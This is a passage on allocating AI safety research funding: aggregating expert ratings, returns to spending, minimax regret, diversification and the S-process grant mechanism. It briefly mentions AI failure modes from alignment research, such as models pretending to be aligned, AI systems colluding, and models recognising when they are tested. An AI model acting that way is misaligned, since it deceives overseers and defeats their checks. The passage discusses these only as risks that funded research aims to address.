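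Reversals can be much larger when a scale groups very different quantities into a few steps. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-point scales for amount and frequency, the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4, but the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper mistakenly puts the car at about 100, which understates the reversal.) *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* adds that such scales can hide the fact that one risk is orders of magnitude larger than another. Differences that large are quite possible among AI risks.

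Multiplying averages also discards information about who gave which rating. If one expert rates a problem 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another rates it 1 and 5, neither thinks it is a good use of money. The averages are 3 and 3, so the problem scores 9. A problem that one expert rates 5 and 5 and the other rates 1 and 1 also scores 9, although the first expert would fund it eagerly.

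Product scores are good enough for cutting a list of 105 areas down to a shortlist, where a few places either way hardly matter. For setting budgets, it is better to ask for expected progress in common units. Here are one adviser's invented answers about a $5 million grant, with the ratings that the same adviser might have given on five-point scales:

| | A: evaluations | D: weight security |
|---|---|---|
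| Importance × tractability | 4 × 5 = 20 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Increase in the chance of success | 10 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| Chance that companies or governments use the result | 80% | 50% |
| Benefit if they do | 100 units | 200 units |
| **Expected benefit** | **8 units** | **15 units** |

A ranks ahead of D on the product score, but D's expected benefit is almost twice as large. Multiplying is legitimate in the expected-benefit calculation because zero means none and 200 units are twice as good as 100. The estimates may be poor, but a colleague can dispute an estimate of "15 percentage points" much more usefully than a rating of "3 out of 5".

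### Equal weights or track records

The evidence is mixed on whether to give more weight to advisers who have been right before. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, report that such weights outperform equal weights in cross-validation studies, which test the weights on questions not used to set them. But those studies asked experts to estimate quantities, such as a price, rather than the probability of an event. Measuring someone's skill with probabilities takes many more test questions.

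Hanea and colleagues therefore tried weighting experts by other signs of skill, such as prior knowledge and openness to changing one's mind. Most of their methods beat the plain mean and median but performed very similarly to one another, so the choice among them may not matter much.

The World Health Organization compared equal weights with performance weights when it asked experts which foods cause disease. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, equal weights tended to be statistically more accurate, while performance weights gave much narrower ranges. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, from the same project, reports that performance weights had the better combined score in 62% of cases, a modest advantage.

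Research on statistical forecasts is less favourable to weighting. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work, describes the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that a simple average often beats more sophisticated weights. One explanation, given in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), is that estimation errors can leave the weights further from the ideal ones than equal weights are. The paper adds that sudden changes in whatever people are forecasting make the problem worse. AI has changed so quickly that an adviser's record from 2024 may be a poor guide to 2027.

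Small tests can also produce extreme weights. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, a seed question gave two experts more than 90% of the weight, and those two gave opposing answers to the main question. The weights were much more even when the experts recorded their answers differently.

For the example fund, C's rank depends on the weight given to Q. If P and R share the rest equally, C comes last when Q's weight is below about 23% and first when it is above about 45%. A short test of the advisers could easily move Q's weight that far by chance, so the fund should keep equal weights unless it has a long record of forecasts on similar questions. Even that might not be enough, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls using such records to weight long-range forecasts an open problem.

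When advisers have no track record, their written reasons offer some information about how good their judgment is. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check more than 55,000 explanations of geopolitical forecasts for 60 patterns, such as use of past cases or oversimplification. The resulting score correlated at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season but only 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones.

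Raters gave explanations a lot of credit for length, but length had almost no relation to forecast accuracy. The fund should therefore be careful not to trust an adviser more because their memo is longer. A poor explanation is a good reason to ask more questions, but this evidence is too weak to justify changing Q's weight from 33% to 20%.

### Experts who share sources

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they all got their view from the same source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a large group whose members copy a few opinion leaders is no more reliable than a few independent people.

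Averaging the ratings of n equally accurate experts is as good as averaging those of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of each pair. If ρ is 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two.

If the fund learned that P and R had relied on the same briefing, it might treat them as a single source, giving Q half the weight and P and R a quarter each. C's mean would rise to 33.8 and A's would fall to 30.0, so C would come first. But P and R rank C last for different reasons, which is some evidence that they reached their ratings independently, so the fund counts them separately. It should still ask each adviser which reports and people they relied on and which AI systems they consulted.

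Double counting is especially easy with AI forecasters. Douven (2026) argues in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that averaging the outputs of language models should help only to the extent that those outputs differ. Fifty answers from one model are probably worth much less than fifty independent opinions. Douven notes that even with human forecasters, the mean or median is often only modestly better than one forecaster picked at random.

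### Combining reasons or conclusions

The fund can combine the advisers' overall estimates or combine their answers to each step and then multiply. The difference can be large, as the chain of claims about C shows:

| Method | Chance that all four claims are true |
|---|---|
| Mean of the advisers' totals | 5.4% |
| Mean for each claim, then multiply | 5.2% |
| Median of the advisers' totals | 1.6% |
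| Median for each claim, then multiply | 8.6% |

The medians differ so much because P doubts that proofs apply to real networks, while R doubts that companies will adopt the methods. Each is in the minority on that claim, so taking the median of each claim separately leaves out both objections, even though either is enough to make the whole chain unlikely.

Legal scholars call a similar problem the doctrinal paradox. A majority of judges can accept each condition for holding a defendant liable while a different majority finds the defendant not liable.

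No general rule determines which method is right. If P is a specialist in how networks learn and R knows the companies well, the fund might use P's figure for claim 3, R's for claim 4 and the medians for the other two, which gives a total of only 0.3%. The fund should decide who is best placed to judge each claim before calculating the total, so that nobody can choose experts to get the result they want.

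### When not to combine

*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a guide to consulting experts, reports that scientists disagree about when combining experts' judgements is justified. It warns that the share of experts who hold a view may not match the probability that the view is right, and suggests reporting views separately when the experts' values differ widely.

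An average can also hide two camps. In the 2023 debate about existential catastrophe from AI, the concerned group finished with a median estimate of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%, a difference of more than 100-fold. A funder who trusts both groups equally might reasonably use the average of about 10%, but should know that perhaps hardly anyone in either group believes it.

Averaging recommended grants is riskier than averaging probabilities. If Q thinks C needs at least $8 million to hire a useful team, while P and R would give it nothing, the average grant is $2.7 million, which all three would consider wasted.

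Differences in values need separate treatment because they are not errors that averaging could cancel out. P and Q might agree on what every grant would achieve, yet rate the problems differently because Q cares more about small chances of extinction. Averaging their points would base the fund's grants on a mixture of values that its board never chose, so the fund should combine only their factual estimates. If the board itself is divided, it can give each side a separate budget.

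Whichever rule a funder uses, it should report the spread of the ratings and the result under at least one other rule. For the example fund, the report could be this short:

| Problem | Lowest and highest rating | Place by mean | Place by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: evaluations | 20–50 | 1st | 1st |
| B: interpretability | 12–28 | 4th | 3rd |
| C: guarantees | 5–60 | 2nd | 4th |
| D: weight security | 8–37 | 3rd | 2nd |

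The fund should choose its main rule before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, supporters of C will argue for the mean because it favors C, and opponents will argue for the median. The example fund uses the mean because it trusts the three advisers equally and Q's more detailed answers roughly support the 60 points. It also reports the median so the board can see that A's first place is secure and that C's second place depends on Q.

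## Turning ratings into a budget

Problem A (evaluations) has the highest mean rating in the example fund, followed by C (mathematical guarantees), D (weight security) and B (interpretability). The fund could follow that ranking by giving A all $20 million, or by splitting the money nearly equally, with a little more than $5 million for A and a little less for B. To choose between these budgets, it needs to know the returns to spending, meaning how much more good is done on a problem as its funding increases.

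### Constant and diminishing returns

If returns are constant, the twentieth million dollars spent on a problem does as much good as the first, and a problem's points can stand for the good done by spending the whole $20 million on it. Each $1 million would then do 1.67 points of good on A, 1.25 on C, 1.17 on D and 0.92 on B. Moving money out of A would always reduce the total, so the best budget would give A everything.

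With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value. Going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. The points now stand for the value of one doubling. If a problem has a mean weight of w points and receives x million dollars, the next dollar adds value in proportion to w/x. The fund should keep moving money to the problem with the highest w/x until the four ratios are equal, which happens when each problem's share of the money equals its share of the points:

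x = $20 million × w/100

A gets $6.67 million, B $3.67 million, C $5.00 million and D $4.67 million, and w/x is 5 for all of them. (With median weights, C would get only $2.5 million.)

Returns can also diminish more slowly than this. If value grows with the square root of spending, quadrupling the spending doubles the value, and the best budget is proportional to the squares of the weights.

| Returns | A | B | C | D |
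|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $20.00m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root | $8.49m | $2.57m | $4.78m | $4.16m |
| Logarithmic | $6.67m | $3.67m | $5.00m | $4.67m |

All three budgets come from the same ratings. The shape of returns can matter more than the ratings, because with logarithmic returns even a crude budget does fairly well. If Q is right, the ideal budget gives C $12 million, but the fund's logarithmic budget gives it only $5 million. Q's ideal split would achieve as much as the fund's budget with $15.0 million, so the fund effectively wastes $5.0 million. It wastes $1.9 million if P is right and $3.2 million if R is right.

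An equal split of $5 million each would waste $5.2 million, $3.3 million and $2.8 million respectively. Using the ratings saves the fund only about $0.4 million on average. They would be worth more if the list were longer and included some poor entries.

### Why research might have logarithmic returns

The best-known argument for logarithmic returns comes from a series of essays Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute, including *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). It starts with a single problem that researchers will solve completely once total spending reaches some threshold, and not at all before. Nobody knows the threshold, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this degree of ignorance is that, for any amount X, the threshold has at most a 30% chance of lying between X and 10X.

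Someone that ignorant might treat every doubling within the plausible range as equally likely to contain the threshold. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of having solved the problem by the time spending reaches z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If the threshold lies between $1 million and $10 billion, and each doubling of spending is equally likely to reach it, then each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra $1 million adds about 1 point when spending is $10 million but only 0.1 points when it is $100 million. These chances are estimated before work begins. A funder who has spent $100 million without success has ruled out half the doublings in the range, so the next $1 million has a 0.2% chance of solving the problem.

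Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a whole field. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first ten cost $10 million altogether, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion, so each tenfold increase in total spending adds roughly the same benefit.

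This requires the problems' difficulties to be spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems to be no more valuable on average than easier ones, and no single solution to be worth far more than the rest. The last condition may well not hold in AI safety, where Q might say that one good guarantee would be worth more than everything else on the list.

The order in which researchers solve the problems makes less difference. Cotton-Barratt modeled researchers working simultaneously on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. As total spending rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of extra money fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns.

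Some evidence from other fields fits the pattern. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have also been roughly steady despite exponentially rising spending, but other causes could explain this. Roland Wagner-Döbler found a logarithmic pattern only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew more like the square root of the total number. It is unclear how well either count measures progress.

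None of this evidence comes from AI safety, which is a young field, so the square-root budget may suit it better. Returns could also fall more slowly if AI systems do more of the research, since a funder can buy computing power faster than it can train scientists. But the square-root and logarithmic budgets differ by less than $2 million on every problem, so choosing between them matters less than deciding whether to treat returns as constant or clearly diminishing.

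Cotton-Barratt also conjectures that a funder who knows how valuable each problem is, but not how hard, should divide the money among all of them at once, in proportion to their value. The fund's logarithmic budget follows the same rule.

### When the logarithmic budget fails

Returns are not logarithmic when part of the cost is known in advance. One of Cotton-Barratt's examples is a problem that combines a task of unknown difficulty with routine work of known cost. No spending below the cost of the routine work can succeed. If C needs at least $8 million to hire a useful team, the $5 million in the logarithmic budget would achieve nothing. The fund would then have to choose between these budgets:

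| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund C at a useful scale | $5.33m | $2.93m | $8.00m | $3.73m |
| Leave C out | $8.89m | $4.89m | 0 | $6.22m |

Funding C would cut every other problem's budget by 40%, so it is worthwhile only if the first $8 million spent on C does more good than those cuts would prevent. The funder could also offer $5 million on condition that someone else provides the other $3 million.

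A problem may instead have a slow, expensive solution that is certain to work. As funding increases, the chance of success rises gradually while researchers look for something quicker, then jumps once there is enough money for the slow method. A funder close to that amount should consider paying all of it, even though each dollar before the jump seemed to achieve little.

A shortage of researchers limits useful spending. If the teams qualified to work on D could use only $3 million in two years, the fund should give them that and divide the remaining $17 million among A, B and C in proportion to their points. A gets $7.39 million, B $4.07 million and C $5.54 million. Spending more on D would mostly raise salaries or attract weaker proposals, although a longer programme could train more people.

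Another fault of the logarithmic rule is that it gives some money to every problem on the list, however weak, because the first dollar spent on any problem appears infinitely valuable. A fund that uses the rule should first remove problems it would not want to fund at all.

### Limiting regret

Regret is how many fewer points a budget achieves than the best budget would, if a given adviser is right. With constant returns, if Q is right, giving everything to A achieves 20 points and giving everything to C would have achieved 60, so the regret is 40 points. A funder who follows the minimax-regret rule finds each possible budget's largest regret and picks the budget for which it is smallest.

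| Budget, constant returns | Regret if P is right | If Q is right | If R is right | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 0 | 40 | 7 | 40 | 33.3 |
| All to C | 40 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 25.0 |
| Half to A, half to C | 20 | 20 | 19.5 | 20 | 29.2 |
| A quarter to each problem | 25 | 35 | 12 | 35 | 25.0 |

Dividing the money equally between A and C limits regret to 20 points but lowers the expected value by 12.5%. No budget can guarantee less regret. The best possible score is 50 points if P is right and 60 if Q is right, an average of 55. No problem averages more than 35 points across those two cases, so any budget's average regret across them is at least 20. Giving a quarter of the money to each problem leads to a higher maximum regret and a lower expected value than dividing it between A and C, so spreading the money as widely as possible is not the best way to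 limit regret.

The economist Charles Manski has argued for using minimax regret in public policy. In *Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity* (2009), he considers a planner who has two treatments for similar people and doesn't know which is better. Minimax regret often leads the planner to give some people one treatment and some the other, which ensures that they don't all get the worse one.

The rule assumes that a point represents the same amount of good from every adviser, but a point from Q may represent less than a point from P. If it represents only a tenth as much, giving everything to A would cause a regret of 4 points instead of 40 if Q is right. The largest regret would then be 7 points, if R is right, and the case for putting half the money into C would disappear.

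Minimax regret also doesn't account for how likely each adviser is to be right. Adding a fourth adviser who gave all 100 points to B would move about $13 million to B, even if the fund thought that adviser had only a 1% chance of being right. A board that uses the rule should therefore decide in advance whose views are credible enough to count. The half-and-half budget may suit a board that could not defend ignoring Q's warning if Q proved right, but 12.5% is a lot to give up for a board that wants to do the most good on average.

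Calculating regret shows which disagreements matter, even for a funder who does not adopt the rule. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who must decide, before knowing how safety research works, how an AI laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator chooses the fixed shares that minimise the largest regret across 13 possibilities, where regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with a choice made knowing how safety research works.

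In the ten cases where safety research does not also make AI more capable, not knowing how it works adds at most 0.28 percentage points to that probability. The regulator would choose nearly the same shares in all ten. When safety research does speed up capabilities, regret reaches 5.9 points in one of the main scenarios, because the speed-up changes how much safety research the regulator can do. These results depend on assumed levels of risk, and Gan compares only shares that stay fixed over time. Still, the results show that experts can disagree widely about how productive safety research is and agree on how much of it to do.

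### Budgets that survive every expert's beliefs

A funder can also rule out some budgets without deciding which experts to trust. One budget "belief dominates" another if it is at least as good according to every set of beliefs and better according to at least one, and the funder can reject any dominated budget. *Robust portfolio decision analysis* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2020) applied this approach to public research on clean energy, where surveys of experts had led to conflicting advice.

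Baker and colleagues used three studies, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Harvard and FEEM, an Italian research institute. In each study, experts estimated how research spending would change the future cost and performance of solar power, nuclear power, liquid biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. Each of the five technologies could get low, medium or high funding, which makes 243 possible budgets. The researchers then used a model of the energy system and economy to calculate the cost of keeping global warming to about 2°C with each of 1,000 combinations of technology costs and efficiencies. The three studies gave different probabilities for these combinations under each budget.

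Only 13 of the 243 budgets survived. These four show the range, with the largest regret calculated from the costs that Baker and colleagues report:

| Budget | Solar | Nuclear | Biofuels | Biomass electricity | Carbon capture | Research cost per year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best by the Massachusetts study | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Low | $47m | $2.7 trillion |
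| Best with equal weights | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | $59m | $1.7 trillion |
| Minimax regret | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | $78m | $1.4 trillion |
| Best by both Harvard and FEEM | High | Medium | Low | High | High | $239m | $4.9 trillion |

All 13 surviving budgets included high funding for biomass electricity and at least medium funding for nuclear power, so the government could go ahead with both while the argument about the rest continued. Baker and colleagues suggest commissioning further studies of solar power and biofuels, which were the most disputed. The options that every surviving budget shares remain safe choices if new evidence narrows the range of plausible beliefs, but they may not if a new expert widens it.

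The agreement on biomass electricity is weaker than it looks. The Harvard study did not separate it from biofuels, so Baker and colleagues assumed the money was divided evenly between the two. High funding for biomass electricity also cost only $17 million a year, compared with $178 million for nuclear power. The analysis used one climate target and one model. It also merged the views of each study's experts before comparing the studies, which hides disagreement among experts in the same study. *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, 2023) extended the method to disagreement among climate impact models as well as experts.

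The example fund can apply the same test. If returns are constant, it should give B nothing, because all three advisers give A more points than B, so moving a dollar from B to A would be an improvement whoever is right. The test doesn't settle how to divide the money among A, C and D, since each is some adviser's first choice.

With logarithmic returns, the result for B is the opposite. Even Q, who gives B the fewest points, would spend $2.4 million on it. The lowest amounts any adviser would choose are $4.0 million for A, $2.4 million for B, $1.0 million for C and $1.6 million for D. Any budget that gives a problem less than its lowest amount is dominated. The fund can therefore commit these amounts, $9 million in total, straight away without exceeding what any adviser would spend on each problem, and argue only about the other $11 million.

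### The case for and against diversifying

Krakovna (2017) argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that nobody knew how advanced AI would work, so research teams should start from different assumptions in the hope that some would be right. On this view, a line of research is worth funding if it covers a reasonable assumption that nobody else is exploring. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose theoretical work was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group shared.

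Some of the uncertainty has since gone. Krakovna wanted someone to work on the safety of less common training methods such as evolution strategies, which is harder to justify now that the leading systems are language models trained in other ways. But a field with more than $1 billion a year can cover far more assumptions than it could with $9 million in 2017. When money is plentiful, overlooking good work because it looks unfamiliar may be a bigger mistake than funding a few bad projects. This applies to the field as a whole, though, and a $20 million fund still has to leave most things out.

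The comparison with investment is also imperfect. Investors diversify because they dislike risk and will accept a lower average return to avoid ruin. A funder who controls a small share of the field's money and wants to do as much good as possible on average doesn't have that reason to diversify. The reason would have to be diminishing returns or the way problems affect one another.

Suppose each $1 million spent on either of two problems adds four percentage points to the chance of solving it. A $20 million budget could then buy an 80% chance of solving one problem or, split evenly, a 40% chance of solving each. In this example, success on one problem doesn't affect the chance of success on the other.

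| | All on one problem | Half on each |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 80% | 64% |
| Both must succeed | 0% | 16% |

A fund choosing between two problems should concentrate its money if solving either one is enough, and split it if safety requires solving both. Diminishing returns can make splitting better even when one solution is enough. Suppose the problems are independent, and for each one the first $10 million buys a 60% chance of success and the next $10 million adds only 20 points. Splitting $20 million would then give an 84% chance of at least one success, compared with 80% from concentrating it.

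That 84% also depends on the two bets failing independently. If they always succeed or fail together, splitting gives only a 60% chance, which is worse than the 80% from concentrating. When both bets have to succeed, this correlation instead raises the chance of success from 36% for independent bets to 60%.

#### Bets that fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines which alignment methods might fail for the same reasons. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

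Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as sudden jumps in AI abilities, models that pretend to be aligned, and AI systems that collude. Three popular methods share most of their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. By Dung and Mai's ratings, all three would fail under five of the seven conditions.

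A better pair is AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes how a model represents concepts internally. The only condition that clearly defeats both is the model generalising dangerously from its alignment training. Dung and Mai conclude that funders should often prefer a method that fails in different circumstances from the leading methods, even if it fails more often.

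The ratings come from argument rather than experiment, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Nobody had shown that debate works in a leading model or combines well with representation engineering. A funder who used the ratings to set a budget would be relying on 49 rough judgements by two people. The ratings are more useful for questioning a portfolio, because they can prompt a funder to ask applicants what would make their method fail and whether the other methods would still work.

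#### Problems that need each other

The example fund's problems are partly complementary. Cutting B could reduce the value of A, since evaluators may need interpretability to tell whether a model has recognised a test. Likewise, a company that uses evaluations to choose a model's safeguards gets little protection if thieves copy the weights. The advisers' points do not capture this because each adviser gave every problem a single number. The fund could ask them to rate a few complete budgets as well as the individual problems.

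When two kinds of work are complementary, the fund can leave one to others if they pay for enough of it. For example, if AI companies already spend enough on weight security to protect the models that the fund evaluates, the fund can put its money into evaluations.

#### Money spread too thin

The IAPS survey listed 105 research areas. If a $20 million fund split its money evenly among them, each would get about $190,000 over two years, perhaps enough for one researcher. Few areas would get a working team, and the fund's staff would have to investigate more than 100 proposals. Dividing the money among four broad problems would avoid this only if the fund didn't then split each share into many tiny grants.

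*The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, makes a mathematical case for equal shares, which is summarized in *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*. An equal split comes close to giving the best worst-case expected value when the uncertainty about every option is similar and high. The example fund does not meet that condition, since its advisers' ratings range from 5 to 60 for C but only from 12 to 28 for B.

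### Correcting the field's allocation

The logarithmic budget of $6.67 million, $3.67 million, $5.00 million and $4.67 million is right for a fund that is the only one paying for work on these problems. If others pay too, the budget is better seen as a guide to dividing the whole field's money, and a small funder should not copy its proportions.

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends that members of a community with shared aims first work out the best allocation for the whole community, then each ask how to move the actual allocation closer to it. The guide points out that the first $10 million for AI alignment research probably does more good than an increase from $100 million to $110 million. If returns are logarithmic, going from $10 million to $20 million does about seven times as much good as going from $100 million to $110 million.

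Suppose other funders will spend $180 million on the four problems over the same two years, so the fund brings the total to $200 million. The amounts are invented.

| $ million | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other funders | 60.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 180.0 |
| Ideal for the whole field | 66.7 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 200.0 |
| Gap | +6.7 | −13.3 | −10.0 | +36.7 | +20.0 |
| The fund copies the ideal shares | 6.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 20.0 |
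| The fund corrects the total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The fund should give everything to D, even though D ranked only third in the mean ratings. This would triple spending on D, which is worth 37 points if each doubling is worth 23.3. Dividing the fund according to the ideal shares would be worth only 23 points, because most of the money would go to problems that already have $50 million or more, where it would make little difference. A larger fund would start to support A as well after giving D $32 million.

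These points must measure the value of doubling total spending on a problem. P, Q and R already took neglectedness into account in their original ratings, so reusing those ratings here would count D's neglect twice. The fund would have to ask them for new ratings, and the table assumes the numbers would be the same.

Simnegar makes the same case with an investment example in *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*. Alice and nine other managers each invest $1 million of a shared $10 million. Alice wants 70% of the total in shares and 30% in bonds, but the other nine are buying only shares. Alice should therefore put her whole $1 million into bonds, even though she prefers shares.

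One reader objected that this gives donors a reason to hide their plans. In the reader's example, 50 managers want only shares and 50 want an equal split between shares and bonds. If all of them invest as they prefer, the total is 75% shares, a fair compromise if the two groups are equally likely to be right. If the second group corrects for the first by buying only bonds, the total is 50% shares and the second group gets what it wants. Simnegar agreed that secrecy would be a bad norm but defended the basic point. In AI safety, the problem is less serious when a small fund fills a gap that a large funder left because it lacked staff than when the small fund tries to cancel out the large funder's judgement.

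Other readers pointed out that the result depends on whose spending is counted. Work to protect democracy may look crowded overall but neglected if a donor counts only effective altruist funders. The example fund should count all spending that advances a problem, including AI companies' own security budgets. Absolute sums matter more than percentages, because a funder that spends only 2% of its money on a problem may still be the largest funder of work on it.

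The large funder may also respond to the fund's grant to D by moving $20 million it had planned to spend on D to A, in which case the fund has in effect paid for A. The fund could often find this out by calling the large funder before committing its money. The example fund doesn't yet have reliable figures for what others will spend, so it keeps the logarithmic budget for now.

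## Letting several judges each control part of the money

The example fund could give advisers P, Q and R a third of the money each, $6.67 million, to spend as they saw fit, instead of looking for a single budget. The board would not need an aggregation rule, and each adviser could use knowledge that doesn't fit into a rating, such as which evaluations team is about to lose its best engineer.

If three advisers each control an equal share of the money and divide it in proportion to their own ratings, the totals are exactly the logarithmic budget from the pooled ratings, because adding equal shares is the same as taking the mean. The totals change once the advisers respond to one another.

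| $ million | A: evaluations | B: interpretability | C: guarantees | D: weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's share | 3.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Q's share | 1.33 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.53 |
| R's share | 2.00 | 1.87 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| **Total** | **6.67** | **3.67** | **5.00** | **4.67** |
| Total if Q reacts | 5.33 | 2.87 | 7.67 | 4.13 |
| Total if all three react | 6.67 | 2.87 | 6.67 | 3.79 |

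Suppose Q sees the others' plans before spending anything. Q wants the whole $20 million split into $4.0 million for A, $2.4 million for B, $12.0 million for C and $1.6 million for D. P and R already plan to spend more than that on A, B and D, and only $1.0 million on C. Q therefore puts the whole $6.67 million into C.

If Q is right about the problems, this cuts the fund's effective waste from $5.0 million to $2.2 million. The waste rises from $1.9 million to $4.2 million if P is right, and from $3.2 million to $5.7 million if R is right. Q gained influence by moving last, without doing anything dishonest.

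P and R can respond in turn. Eventually P spends all its money on A, Q spends all its money on C, and R splits its money between B and D. At that point, none of them can do better by changing plans alone. R does worst because the other two have left it to pay for two problems.

### Why funders hide their plans and wait

P and R would have done better to keep their plans from Q, or to wait until Q had committed. Separate foundations have the same incentive. Suppose two funders both want to support an evaluations team that needs $2 million. If the first pays the whole sum, the second has $2 million more for projects that only it cares about. Each therefore has a reason to say little and wait, and the team may run out of money in the meantime. The grantmaking platform Lightcone Commons says that in nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last". Investors have the opposite incentive, since going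 early gets them more equity for each dollar.

One remedy is to repay whoever funds a project first. In a comment on *When you donate can matter more than where*, a reader imagines a small funder giving a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later giving it $500,000, of which $50,000 goes back to the small funder. The small funder, which previously had a reason to avoid projects that Coefficient will like, would then have a reason to look for them. This works best if small funders are faster, and it doesn't help a project that only the small funder likes.

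Another remedy is a matching pledge, where a funder promises to give only if others do. The most developed attempt puts all the judges into one simulation and shows everyone where the money would go.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses a method called the S-process, for "simulation process", which Tallinn developed with Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and two others. Funders choose between four and twelve "recommenders" for each round and keep the final say over every grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. A round goes roughly like this:

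1. Organisations apply. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a speculation grant, a quick early grant that one of a group of trusted individuals can approve.
2. The recommenders declare conflicts of interest and look through the applications.
3. For each application they assess, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding.
4. The recommenders meet several times, mostly to discuss applications on which they disagree, and revise their curves.
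5. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
6. The software gives each recommender a budget based on those curves. The recommenders then take simulated turns, each placing a small sum, $1,000 in a 2021 round, wherever their own curve is highest after counting what others have placed.
7. The funder looks at the resulting grants, adjusts them if necessary and decides how much to give in total.

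Suppose a recommender thinks an organisation could use up to $400,000, with the value of each extra dollar falling in a straight line from 10 to zero. A second organisation's first dollar is worth 6. The recommender funds the first organisation until its next dollar is also worth 6, at $160,000, and then alternates between the two. If the first organisation could use only $200,000, it would reach that point at $80,000. Applicants who can plausibly ask for more therefore tend to get more, even when their first dollar is no more valuable.

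If P, Q and R took turns this way, using their ratings and logarithmic returns, they would reach the allocation in the last row of the table. The simulation makes the reactions automatic, so nobody gains by learning the others' plans early. C gets $6.67 million instead of $5.00 million because the system gives an advantage to problems that one judge strongly supports over those that everyone mildly supports. By the pooled ratings, this result is about as good as a logarithmic budget of $19.6 million, so the loss is small.

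Recommenders can still game the process by rating an organisation low when they expect someone else to fund it. Habryka told Chen, in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, that this is one reason the funder should act last. The funder can check whether anyone's curves look dishonest and give that person less money to direct. A funder who dislikes the simulated grants can also withdraw, so this process requires much less trust than giving money to a foundation in advance.

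#### Recent rounds

SFF has regularly given away more than it planned. Its 2024 main round came to $19.9 million. In 2025 the figure was $34.9 million, against an estimate of $10 million to $20 million, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The 2026 main round reached $63.6 million, against an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. SFF lists Dustin Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as a source of many of the 2026 grants. Most of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* put AI's share of the funding for the 89 organisations recommended in 2025 at about 86%.

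SFF's 2025 round had six recommenders in the main track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track, although all could fund any eligible application. SFF expected the freedom and fairness tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the freedom track directed $14.0 million, almost as much as the main track's $15.0 million, and the fairness track only $1.8 million. Another $3.6 million was allocated using a "synthetic mean recommender", which averages everyone's curves. The funder can therefore let individuals control most of the money and allocate the rest according to their pooled judgments.

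Individual grants varied just as much by track. SecureDNA, which develops screening for dangerous DNA orders, got $1,423,000 from the main track, $77,000 from the freedom track and nothing from the fairness track. These gaps may overstate the disagreement, because a recommender who likes an organisation may give it nothing once others have funded it. The recommenders' curves would show whether this happened, but SFF publishes only the grants.

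Funders who share recommenders can also receive different grant recommendations. In 2026, Tallinn's recommended grant to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, was about twice Moskovitz's. Moskovitz's recommended grant to Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, was nearly three times Tallinn's.

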